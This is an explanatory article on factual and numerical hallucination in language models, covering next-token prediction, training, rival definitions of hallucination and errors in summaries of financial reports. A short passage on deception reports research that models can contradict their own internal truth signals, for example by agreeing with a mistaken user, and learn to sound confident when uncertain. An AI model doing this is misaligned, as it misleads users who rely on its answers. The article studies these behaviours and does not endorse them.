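# Factual and quantitative hallucination in language models: what it is, how common it is, and why instructions do not remove it

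## How does a language model come to state something it does not know?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Sometimes a model states a name, date or figure that nothing supports, in the same fluent tone as its true statements. Researchers call this hallucination.

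In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, through the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, has his birthday in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

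Each reply gives a false date for a person, so it is both a factual and a quantitative error. The question asked for the date only "if you know", but the model answered without knowing it. Even a reader who had never heard of Kalai could tell that at least two of the replies were wrong, because all three dates were different. The test is short enough to follow from start to finish, but it can't show how often such errors happen, because it consists of one question put three times to one model from spring 2025.

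### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words or parts of words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which might be split into D/EEP/SEE/K. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats these steps many times to produce a reply.

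The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. In the notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, a sequence of words w₁ to wₙ has the probability

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given what came before". Suppose, with invented figures, that "15-06" consists of the tokens "15", "-" and "06". If the model gives "15" a probability of 4% after the question, the hyphen nearly 100%, and "06" a probability of 10%, then the complete date has a probability of about 0.4%. Every other date has its own figure, and so does the reply "I don't know". When the probability is spread over many dates, a random pick can bring up a different one each time, and this is how one question can yield three birthdays. Nothing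 in the procedure looks up a register of births, unless someone has added a search tool.

### Pretraining and what a model can recall

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a technical review of the company's models. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company's paper on a later model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the material as plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the sentences are not labeled true or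 false.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", which a base model may well complete with a date even if his birthday never appeared in the training text.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from training, without a document or a search. It recalls by predicting tokens, not by looking up entries in a store, and it does this whether the question is about Einstein's birthday or Kalai's. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the process as one that "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts". When many texts repeat a fact, the plausible continuation is nearly always true, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

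A second test in the 2025 paper shows models answering a question that their parametric knowledge does not cover. Kalai and colleagues asked three systems for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none searched the web. ChatGPT named a dissertation from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama one from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound plausible for a computer scientist (DeepSeek's was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning"), but none is correct. The real dissertation dates from 2001.

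If the question had come with Kalai's curriculum vitae, including his birth date, the model could have copied the date from it, and a reader could have checked the reply against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls a task "closed-domain" when the output should contain only information from the input, as in a summary. Web search works similarly, because the software fetches pages and adds them to the model's input. The model still writes by prediction, so a source makes the right tokens much more probable but does not guarantee them.

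### Prompts and system prompts

The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing. In the birthday test, the relevant part is two short sentences. Companies that offer a chatbot usually put their own text, called the system prompt (or system message), before the user's words. It gives standing directions on role, tone and length, and may include a line about admitting ignorance. The model receives both texts as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each begins. A condition such as "if you know" is therefore just more text that influences the next token, and it does not start a separate check.

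Text placed before a user's instructions can change a model's behavior a good deal, even without further training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a fair comparison for their newly trained InstructGPT models, so two of them competed to find the opening text that would best make GPT-3, a base model, behave as though it followed instructions. Each spent an hour searching. The winning text improved GPT-3's replies, but raters still preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model 71% of the time.

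### How a model learns to follow instructions

A base model given a question may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, the second stage, trains it to answer. The model also learns most of its instruction following in this stage. Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including its requirements for form, length and tone.

The recipe of Ouyang and colleagues is the classic one. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any reply a single score r. The training ties the scores to human choices:

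probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two replies have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one. If reply A scores 2 points higher, a rater would choose it about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the model from changing too much from the version that had imitated the contractors.

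The model learned to follow instructions because replies that followed them tended to score well. Ouyang and colleagues also told the contractors to consider whether replies were true, and the contractors did, but they could reward a reply only for what they could see in it or find out about it.

DeepSeek-V3 went through the same kinds of step, supervised fine-tuning (imitation of examples) and then reinforcement learning, with some rewards from fixed rules and others from a model. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the report on a smaller reasoning model, gives an example of a rule-based reward. One sample task is to give tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. A program checks each condition, and the reward for instruction following is 1 if the reply meets all of them and 0 otherwise, regardless of how good the tips are.

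Practice seems to affect instruction following differently from other skills. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on a full set of examples with training on smaller, carefully selected subsets. The subsets gave better results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set did better on a test of instruction following. The researchers infer that instruction following depends more on the range of examples than on the quality of each one. This is one comparison, but their inference is consistent with a model learning to follow instructions from many cases.

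### Why "DD-MM" is easier to check than "if you know"

That comparison used IFEval, a test from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of 25 kinds of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum number of words, all lower case or no commas. A simple program can check from the reply alone whether it complies.

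In one example, a model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, with name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. It passes because the program only counts words, so it would also pass with any other name and year.

Even instructions about form can be hard to check. If a model is told to end an email with a fixed postscript and prints it in bold, a strict comparison of characters marks the response as wrong, so Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that ignores such markup. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which extended IFEval to prompts with many instructions at once, compared rule-based checks with the verdicts of a language model acting as judge and found the rules more reliable.

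"DD-MM" is an instruction of this kind. A one-line program that checks for two digits, a hyphen and two digits would pass all three of DeepSeek-V3's replies.

No such program exists for the condition "if you know". A rater with Kalai's birth certificate could mark 15-06 as wrong, though even that takes evidence from outside the reply. If the model had guessed the right day, for which OpenAI puts the odds at 1 in 365, she would have marked the reply correct even though the model had broken the condition. Whether the model "knew" depends on how the reply relates to what the model can reliably recall, and the four digits alone do not show that.

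Ouyang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they wanted to measure honesty. This required comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". They instead measured only whether statements were true on a standard set of questions, and whether replies to closed-domain tasks contained invented material, which a rater could check against the source.

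The birthday test gives indirect evidence of whether the model had learned the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, which strongly suggests it had no settled answer to recall. Three identical dates would have been weaker evidence that it had learned the correct one, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Kalai and colleagues were looking for an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or states that the answer is not known. Their 2026 paper replaces the birthday question with one about what the letters PGGB stand for, and more recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion. Kalai and colleagues remark that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context. An abstention is as hard to judge from the text as a date is, because "I don't know" may be accurate, or the model may have been able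 to answer correctly if it had tried.

The birthday prompt does not invite an invented date on any ordinary reading, though its wording could be clearer. It tells the model what to do if it knows the birthday but not what to do otherwise, and "just respond with DD-MM" might even seem to rule out answering "I don't know".

Such conditions do affect some models. In an experiment for the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how much credit they would get for abstaining, and the models abstained more often as the credit rose. By late 2026, some models rarely guess when the prompt tells them to abstain if unsure, while others guess most of the time. Training or testing for this requires finding out whether each model can answer each question reliably, whereas the rule for DD-MM is the same for every model.

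## What counts as a hallucination?

The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were clearly hallucinations, but researchers define the word in different ways. Some count a true statement as a hallucination if it does not come from the text the model was summarising. Others do not count a false answer if the model learned it from its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which compares measures of a model's uncertainty with its hallucinations, notes that what a test measures depends on the definition it uses.

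An invented example helps to keep the definitions apart. A leaflet printed in 2019 gives two facts about the town of Aldermere: it has 12,000 inhabitants, and its hospital opened in 1962. The town has since grown to 15,000. In 2026 someone gives the leaflet to a model and asks for a summary. The model might write any of these sentences:

- "Aldermere has 12,000 inhabitants." This is faithful to the leaflet but no longer true.
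- "The hospital has 80 beds." This is true, but the leaflet does not mention beds.
- "The hospital opened in 1975." This contradicts the leaflet and is false.
- "The hospital opened in 1962." The leaflet supports this, and it is true.

### Translations and summaries

An early use of "hallucination" for computer-written text comes from machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; usually cited as Lee et al., after co-author Katherine Lee) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". It also describes a way to provoke such translations by making a small change to the input and checking whether quality collapses.

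*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes one such test. The test uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The researchers scored a translation, disturbed the process by inserting a marker for an unknown word, and scored the new result. They counted a hallucination if the first translation scored at least 20 and the second no more than 3. They also measured how much each word of the original sentence contributed to the output, and found that the original contributed little when the model was hallucinating.

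In machine translation, an output counts as a hallucination only if it departs almost completely from the source sentence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors and notes that unprovoked ones are rare. A single wrong number would hardly count. If a translation of the leaflet turned 12,000 into 21,000 and got everything else right, its BLEU score would barely change.

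*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a much stricter definition. A summary contains a hallucination if the document does not support any one span of words in it, even if that span is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. One of the paper's examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London. A language model's summary and the journalist's original summary both correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never mentioned the year, so "2016" counts as a hallucination in both. By the same reasoning, the 80 beds in Aldermere are a hallucination and the outdated population is not.

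Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge if the result is factual, but conceded that researchers had reached no consensus on this. In their study, annotators checked five summaries of each of 500 articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist, and found that over 90% of the hallucinations that added outside material were wrong. Those systems are old, though, and the pretrained models among them had the highest share of true additions. A current model's additions are probably true more often, so it matters more now whether true additions count as hallucinations.

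### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where the material came from. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the document and extrinsic if it added something new. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) kept the two terms but redefined them, and its definitions became standard. Under these definitions, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has begun clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic whether or not the claim is true.

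The two versions can classify the same error differently. One summary of the Goldsmith article described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues called this intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, and the summary combined them wrongly. By the test of Ji and colleagues, the error is extrinsic because the article does not establish whether Khan had ever been mayor. The wrong opening date for the hospital gets the opposite labels. It is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues because the year 1975 appears nowhere in the leaflet (they put the wrong first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith in the same class), but intrinsic for Ji and colleagues because it contradicts the leaflet's date of 1962. Anyone comparing rates of "intrinsic hallucination" across papers therefore has to check which test each paper used.

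Ji and colleagues also distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Some earlier work had treated the source as the standard for fact, which erased the difference. Their survey defines faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so the standard is still the source. The source varies by task, and they noted that for questions with no document attached, researchers mostly took it to be knowledge of the world.

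### The facts as the standard

That last case is normal for a chatbot answering from memory. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed two broad classes. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. Examples from the survey include crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone and claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or supplied context, or from the model's own reasoning.

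Huang and colleagues define hallucination so broadly that the word covers most of the mistakes a chatbot can make. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is true, but they classify it as a hallucination because it ignores the instruction. In another, a model solving an equation correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3, which they count as a hallucination because it is logically inconsistent.

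Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination more narrowly, as a plausible falsehood. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and treat hallucinations as a special case of error. They class "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error, though it asserts nothing false about the world, and "I don't know" as valid. They also count falsehoods about the prompt as hallucinations. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word has one D and appeared in the question.

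The most demanding version comes from the theory of computation. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, restates it from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Suppose a function f gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s, and write h[i] for a model after i stages of training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

for every stage i there is an input s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

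The proof lists all the models in a given class, at all stages of training, and constructs a function f whose output differs from each model's on at least one input. Every computable model therefore hallucinates with respect to some f. Cossio concludes that hallucination is an innate limitation that no improvement in design or training can remove.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Since f allows only one correct output, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f has an answer. Kalai and colleagues treat the same reply as valid, and observe that a model that always gave it would make no errors. The theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't settle whether a model has to state falsehoods.

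### The training data as the standard

Yejin Bang and Ziwei Ji had both worked on the 2022 survey. In *HalluLens* (2025), they and their colleagues objected that Huang and colleagues had mixed up hallucination with poor factuality. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. To identify hallucination, Bang and colleagues proposed comparing the output only with the model's training data and input. They redefined an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input.

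Bang and colleagues give two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers in December 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is wrong, because Paris hosted the games that summer, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 games on Mars. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is factually correct.

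Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This rule looks odd when applied to popular misconceptions. Under it, "Edison invented the light bulb" is not a hallucination, although Huang and colleagues list it as one that a model picks up from misinformation in its training data.

The rule is also hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues therefore take some questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. They also ask about things that do not exist, which no training data can describe. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* adopts their tests and accepts the Wikipedia assumption as an approximation that is at least stated openly.

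The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. Training a model to abstain helps when it makes up answers, though this doesn't add to its knowledge. If it faithfully repeats something out of date, it needs newer information.

### A definition with the standard left open

All of these definitions compare an output with something, but they disagree mostly about what that something should be. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a general definition. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its June 2026 revision divides the definition into the following parts.

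The reference world model W is whatever counts as the truth for the task. It may be a document, a database, a chess position or the public record. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are allowed. The view function V selects the part of this world that is relevant to an input x:

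V(W, x) ⊆ S × H.

In practice, Liu and colleagues treat the view as the source material given to the model. For a summary, this is the whole article, and for a question answered from memory, it is empty. The conflict policy P determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. For example, a policy might let a retrieved document override the model's memory.

Once W and P are fixed, a truth function T assigns a value to every single claim c that a reader can find in the output:

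T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}.

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article about a company whose quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts had expected. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that the company exceeded expectations. With the article as W, the claim about expectations is false, and one false claim is enough for the summary to count as a hallucination.

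Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on the choice of W, the reference it is checked against. Suppose the prompt includes a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is a hallucination if W is the passage, but correct if W is the real world.

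Most earlier definitions look like special cases of this one. If W is the source document and the policy is that nothing overrides it, the definition covers the intrinsic hallucinations of Ji and colleagues. If W is real-world facts, it covers plausible falsehoods. If W is the training data and the prompt, and the policy is that support anywhere in the training data is enough, it comes close to the definition of Bang and colleagues. The definition also applies to software agents. If a web page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, an agent that reports clicking "Submit" has hallucinated.

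The fit is poor where W contains no information either way, because T is then "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown. The output counts as a hallucination because of the capital, but if the model had given only the population, the made-up figure would not have counted. Extrinsic hallucinations in the sense of Ji and colleagues would not count either, nor would much of what Bang and colleagues test for by asking about things that do not exist.

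One could close the gap by adding a rule to R that the source is complete, so anything missing from it is false. In the earnings example, Liu and colleagues describe the article as complete, but they don't say that this makes every addition false. With such a rule, the definition would give the same verdict as Maynez and colleagues on the 80 beds, but only by treating a true statement as false.

### Verdicts on the leaflet

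The table applies each definition to the four sentences about Aldermere, on the assumption that the model's training data included the number of hospital beds. The translation standard is meant for judging an output as a whole, so it fits here only by analogy.

| Definition | Standard of truth | "12,000 inhabitants" (faithful, false) | "80 beds" (true, unsupported) | "opened in 1975" (contradictory, false) | "opened in 1962" (supported, true) |
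|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Source, loosely | No | No | No | No |
| Maynez and colleagues | Source | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Source | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts, and also the user's input | Yes, factuality | Unclear | Yes, both classes | No |
| Kalai and colleagues | Facts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
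| Bang and colleagues | Training data and input | No | Unclear | Yes, intrinsic | No |
| Liu and colleagues, W = leaflet | Leaflet | No | No (unknown) | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, W = current records | Facts | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The two unclear entries are unclear because the definitions are loosely worded. Huang and colleagues define this kind of unfaithfulness as a discrepancy with the context, and an extra fact is not obviously a discrepancy. Yet elsewhere they treat "South Korea" as a hallucination when a model adds it to a summary about a Dr. Kim. Under Bang and colleagues' definitions, the bed count is not an extrinsic hallucination, because the training data contained it. But their description of intrinsic hallucination includes output that the input does not support, so the bed count would count as intrinsic.

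Leaving translation aside, only the sentence that gives 1975 counts as a hallucination under every definition. A workable general definition is therefore content that a model presents as true but that neither its source text nor the facts support. For tasks that demand strict faithfulness to the source, such as summarising a patient's record, it is still useful to count true additions as extrinsic hallucinations.

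A fifth sentence is a harder case for the unified definition. Suppose the model had written that Aldermere has 15,000 inhabitants, which is correct but contradicts the leaflet. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, whether this is a hallucination depends on the policy P. It is a hallucination if the leaflet overrides other information, but not if current records override the leaflet. Neither policy is correct in general. A historian summarising the town's publicity needs the leaflet's 12,000, whereas an official planning school places needs 15,000.

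Under this definition, the hard cases depend on the choice of W and P, which Liu and colleagues concede can be subjective. They also let test designers decide how to split a text into claims and how to treat hedges. "The population is probably 12,000" falls outside their framework unless the model gives a testable probability, such as 70%. It still helps to state the choice of W and P explicitly. If one company reports hallucinations in 2% of its summaries and another in 5%, nobody can tell which product is better until both state what they checked the summaries against.

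### Errors, old facts, fiction and lies

Some failures resemble hallucinations but are ordinary errors, such as misspellings and bad plans. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that understands its situation correctly but still chooses a poor course of action, which is a planning error rather than a hallucination.

Researchers disagree about whether outdated answers, like the one in the Tokyo example, count as hallucinations. Huang and colleagues include answers that used to be correct in their discussion of the causes of hallucination, while Bang and colleagues exclude them. The distinction makes no practical difference to a user who needs today's population, because the answer is wrong either way. It matters more to a developer, because a model that gives an old figure may be reproducing its training data perfectly, with no sign of uncertainty. An instruction to abstain when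 unsure is therefore unlikely to catch the error.

Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended tasks such as continuing a text require a model to hallucinate. In the general sense given above, however, a story about an imaginary town contains no hallucination, because the model does not present the town as real. If the user then asks for a historical note to accompany the story, any dates in the note are claims about the world, and invented ones count as hallucinations.

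Deliberate deception is the hardest to separate from hallucination. Philosophers have traditionally defined lying as saying something you believe is false, intending the listener to believe it, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake believes what he says. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are true, and that its output can still contradict this information, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken user. They list this among the causes of hallucination, though it looks less like ignorance than the three different birthdays do. This doesn't settle whether a model intends anything, and readers can't tell from a false date alone what produced it.

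Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the cause of a false claim matters. In their discussion, they exclude cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident anyway, and call these incentive errors. Under their formula, though, a false claim is a hallucination whatever its cause. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by being overconfident. Under the exclusion, a wrong date for Kalai's birthday might not count as a hallucination, and a tester would have to look inside the model to find out. The formula is easier to use because a tester can apply it to the text.

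### The dispute over the word

In computer vision, "hallucination" originally referred to something desirable. Ji and colleagues trace the term to Baker and Kanade's work on super-resolution, in which software adds plausible detail to a low-resolution image. Vision researchers later used it for the detection of objects that are not there, which is closer to the present use. For text, Ji and colleagues defend the word by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text also seems to rest on something real and is hard to spot at first glance.

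One objection to the word "hallucination" is that a language model does not perceive anything when it states someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the failure differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

"Confabulation" avoids this problem. Doctors use it for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented recollections and have no intention to deceive. This fairly describes a model that supplies a date it never learned. Beren Millidge argued for the term in a 2023 essay, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*. The term suits summaries less well, because a model that writes 1975 when the leaflet it is summarizing says 1962 is not filling a gap in its memory.

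In "ChatGPT is bullshit", the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that "bullshit" is a better term than "hallucination" for what ChatGPT produces. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who do not care whether what they say is true. They argue that chatbots are meant to produce convincing text and that the same process generates their true and false sentences, so a false sentence is not a malfunction, as "hallucination" would suggest. They also think the term encourages the wrong fix, because people who believe a model misperceives will try to connect it to better sources, which in the philosophers' view had not worked. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident only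 that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, because they doubt that chatbots have intentions.

The point about a single process is sound and matches how models generate text. The point about sources is weaker now, because Liu and colleagues report that retrieval substantially reduces hallucinations, although models can still misread what they retrieve. Indifference is also an awkward description of models that abstain more often when they get more credit for it, and the word "bullshit" doesn't explain why some current models guess far less than others when told to abstain if unsure. Hicks and colleagues could answer that a program may be sensitive to its own reliability without caring about truth, and they may be right.

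However, "bullshit" is too broad a term for measurement. On this account, a chatbot's correct answers are also bullshit, so the rate would be 100% for every model. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or replace the entrenched term "hallucination".

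## How does a wrong number differ from a wrong fact?

A false date or revenue figure is a false statement, so the general definition of hallucination covers it. Numbers still need separate treatment, because checking whether a number appears in the source does not show whether it is correct. Suppose a company's report contains the line "Revenue was $412m, up from $380m". If a model writes in its summary that revenue grew 8.4%, the figure is correct even though it is not in the report, because the increase of $32m is 8.4% of $380m. If the model writes that revenue "grew to $380m", the figure is in the report but belongs to the previous year. Names seldom cause this difficulty, because they cannot be calculated from other information in the source.

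### No agreed definition

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of quantitative hallucination, which many call numerical hallucination. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, acknowledge this and use the term broadly, for numerical output that is incorrect, inconsistent or implausible even though the text around it reads well. Their examples include miscounting, copying a number wrongly, substituting one number for another and making up values. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) defines it more narrowly, for summaries, as quantities that appear in the output but not in the input. That definition counts 8.4% as a hallucination but not "grew to $380m", although only the second would mislead someone relying on the summary.

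In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) check numbers against the facts rather than against a source. One of their six types of hallucination, "numeric nuisance", covers numbers about past events, such as dates, ages and sums of money, that do not match what happened. If a summary says that the company employs 2,100 people and this happens to be right, the figure falls outside their category, even though the model had no basis for it.

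A quantitative hallucination can be defined as a number, date, count, rate or claim about size or change that a model presents as true without support. A claim counts as supported if a reader can derive it from the source by arithmetic.

### Types of error in one summary

*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of numeric hallucination in summaries of financial reports: fabricated numbers, arithmetic errors, rounding errors and context mismatches, in which a real number describes the wrong thing. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes scale errors, where the digits are right but the magnitude is wrong. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) adds claims that imply a quantity without giving a numeral. The table applies these types to the invented company.

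| Sentence in the summary | Type | Comparison with the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue grew 8.4%." | Derivable, so supported | 32 ÷ 380 = 8.4% |
| "Revenue grew 8.5%." | Rounding error | 8.42% rounds to 8.4% |
| "Revenue grew 12%." | Arithmetic error | The two figures give 8.4% |
| "Revenue grew to $380m." | Context mismatch | $380m is the previous year's revenue |
| "Revenue was $412." | Scale error | The word "million" is missing |
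| "The company employs 2,100 people." | Fabricated number | The report gives no staff numbers |
| "Headcount was stable." | Claim without a numeral | The report gives no staff numbers |

A program that only looks up each number in the source would do badly here. It would reject the correct 8.4%, accept $380m, and find nothing to look up in "Headcount was stable". People can easily overlook that last sentence too, but an investor could act on it as readily as on a figure.

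A reader who sees "12%" can't tell whether the model calculated badly or fabricated the number without calculating. The cause of some other errors is easier to infer. If the summary had said 7.8%, the model would probably have divided the increase by the new revenue of $412m instead of the old $380m.

In the terms of Ji and colleagues, the two sentences about staff are extrinsic hallucinations and the other errors are intrinsic.

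### Early work on news summaries

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied hallucinations in seven kinds of quantity: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "second", and plain counts. One of their examples is an article about an eruption of Mount Sinabung in Indonesia, which also mentioned that an eruption in 2014 had killed more than a dozen people. In a model's summary, the new eruption had killed at least 11 people and injured at least 20. The model had apparently moved the deaths from one eruption to the other and changed the number, so a single sentence can combine a context mismatch with a fabrication.

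Another article described a telephone fraud and mentioned one victim who had lost 5,000. In the summary, the fraudsters took more than 100,000 from hundreds of customers. Both summaries read like ordinary news. Zhao and colleagues chose to study quantities partly because readers may not notice a wrong one unless it is wildly inaccurate.

The models may have learned this from their training data, which paired each BBC article with a one-sentence introduction by a journalist, usually the article's author. About 55% of the introductions contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test examples contained a quantity that also appeared in the rest of the article. Some of the other quantities were harmless rewordings, but a model trained to imitate such introductions is often trained to write figures that are missing from its source. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that checked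 the quantities in several candidate summaries and ranked the best-supported one highest, an early form of automatic tracing.

### "Numeric nuisance" and the stakes

Three years later, Rawte and colleagues collected 75,000 passages from 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Half the prompts were New York Times tweets and half were false headlines from the fact-checking site Politifact. Crowd workers labelled the hallucinations sentence by sentence. They marked 16,245 sentences as "numeric nuisance" and 42,544 as containing invented quotations.

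In the paper's example, the prompt said only that Twitter had reportedly laid off more workers. The model added that the company was cutting 8% of its workforce, or roughly 600 people. The actual cut was 200 people, about 10%. The prompt didn't ask for a figure, so the model could have avoided the mistake by leaving the numbers out.

How much harm a wrong number can do depends on what the number is for. Rawte and colleagues rated numeric nuisance as a mild category, meaning that its effects are superficial. But Ji and colleagues give a medical example in which a summary misstates the target range for patients' oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A patient could be seriously harmed if a nurse acted on that mistake.

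### The 2024 study of financial reports

Cao and colleagues asked five commercial models to summarise part of 1,000 annual reports filed by American companies on Form 10-K. The models were given the section where managers discuss the year's results, which averaged about 17,000 words and nearly 500 numbers. GPT-3.5 and a model from Cohere could not do the task properly (831 of GPT-3.5's 1,000 summaries contained no numbers), so the analysis focused on GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 2.

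Summaries by Claude 2.1 contained 11.56 numbers on average, of which 2.76 did not appear in the report being summarized. Summaries by GPT-4 averaged 5.81 numbers, of which 0.46 did not appear. But most of these absent numbers were legitimate. For Claude 2.0, 86% of them came from simple operations such as rounding, subtracting or calculating a rate of change. A number that does appear in the report can also be a hallucination, for example if a summary describes $75 million in profit as $75 million in debt.

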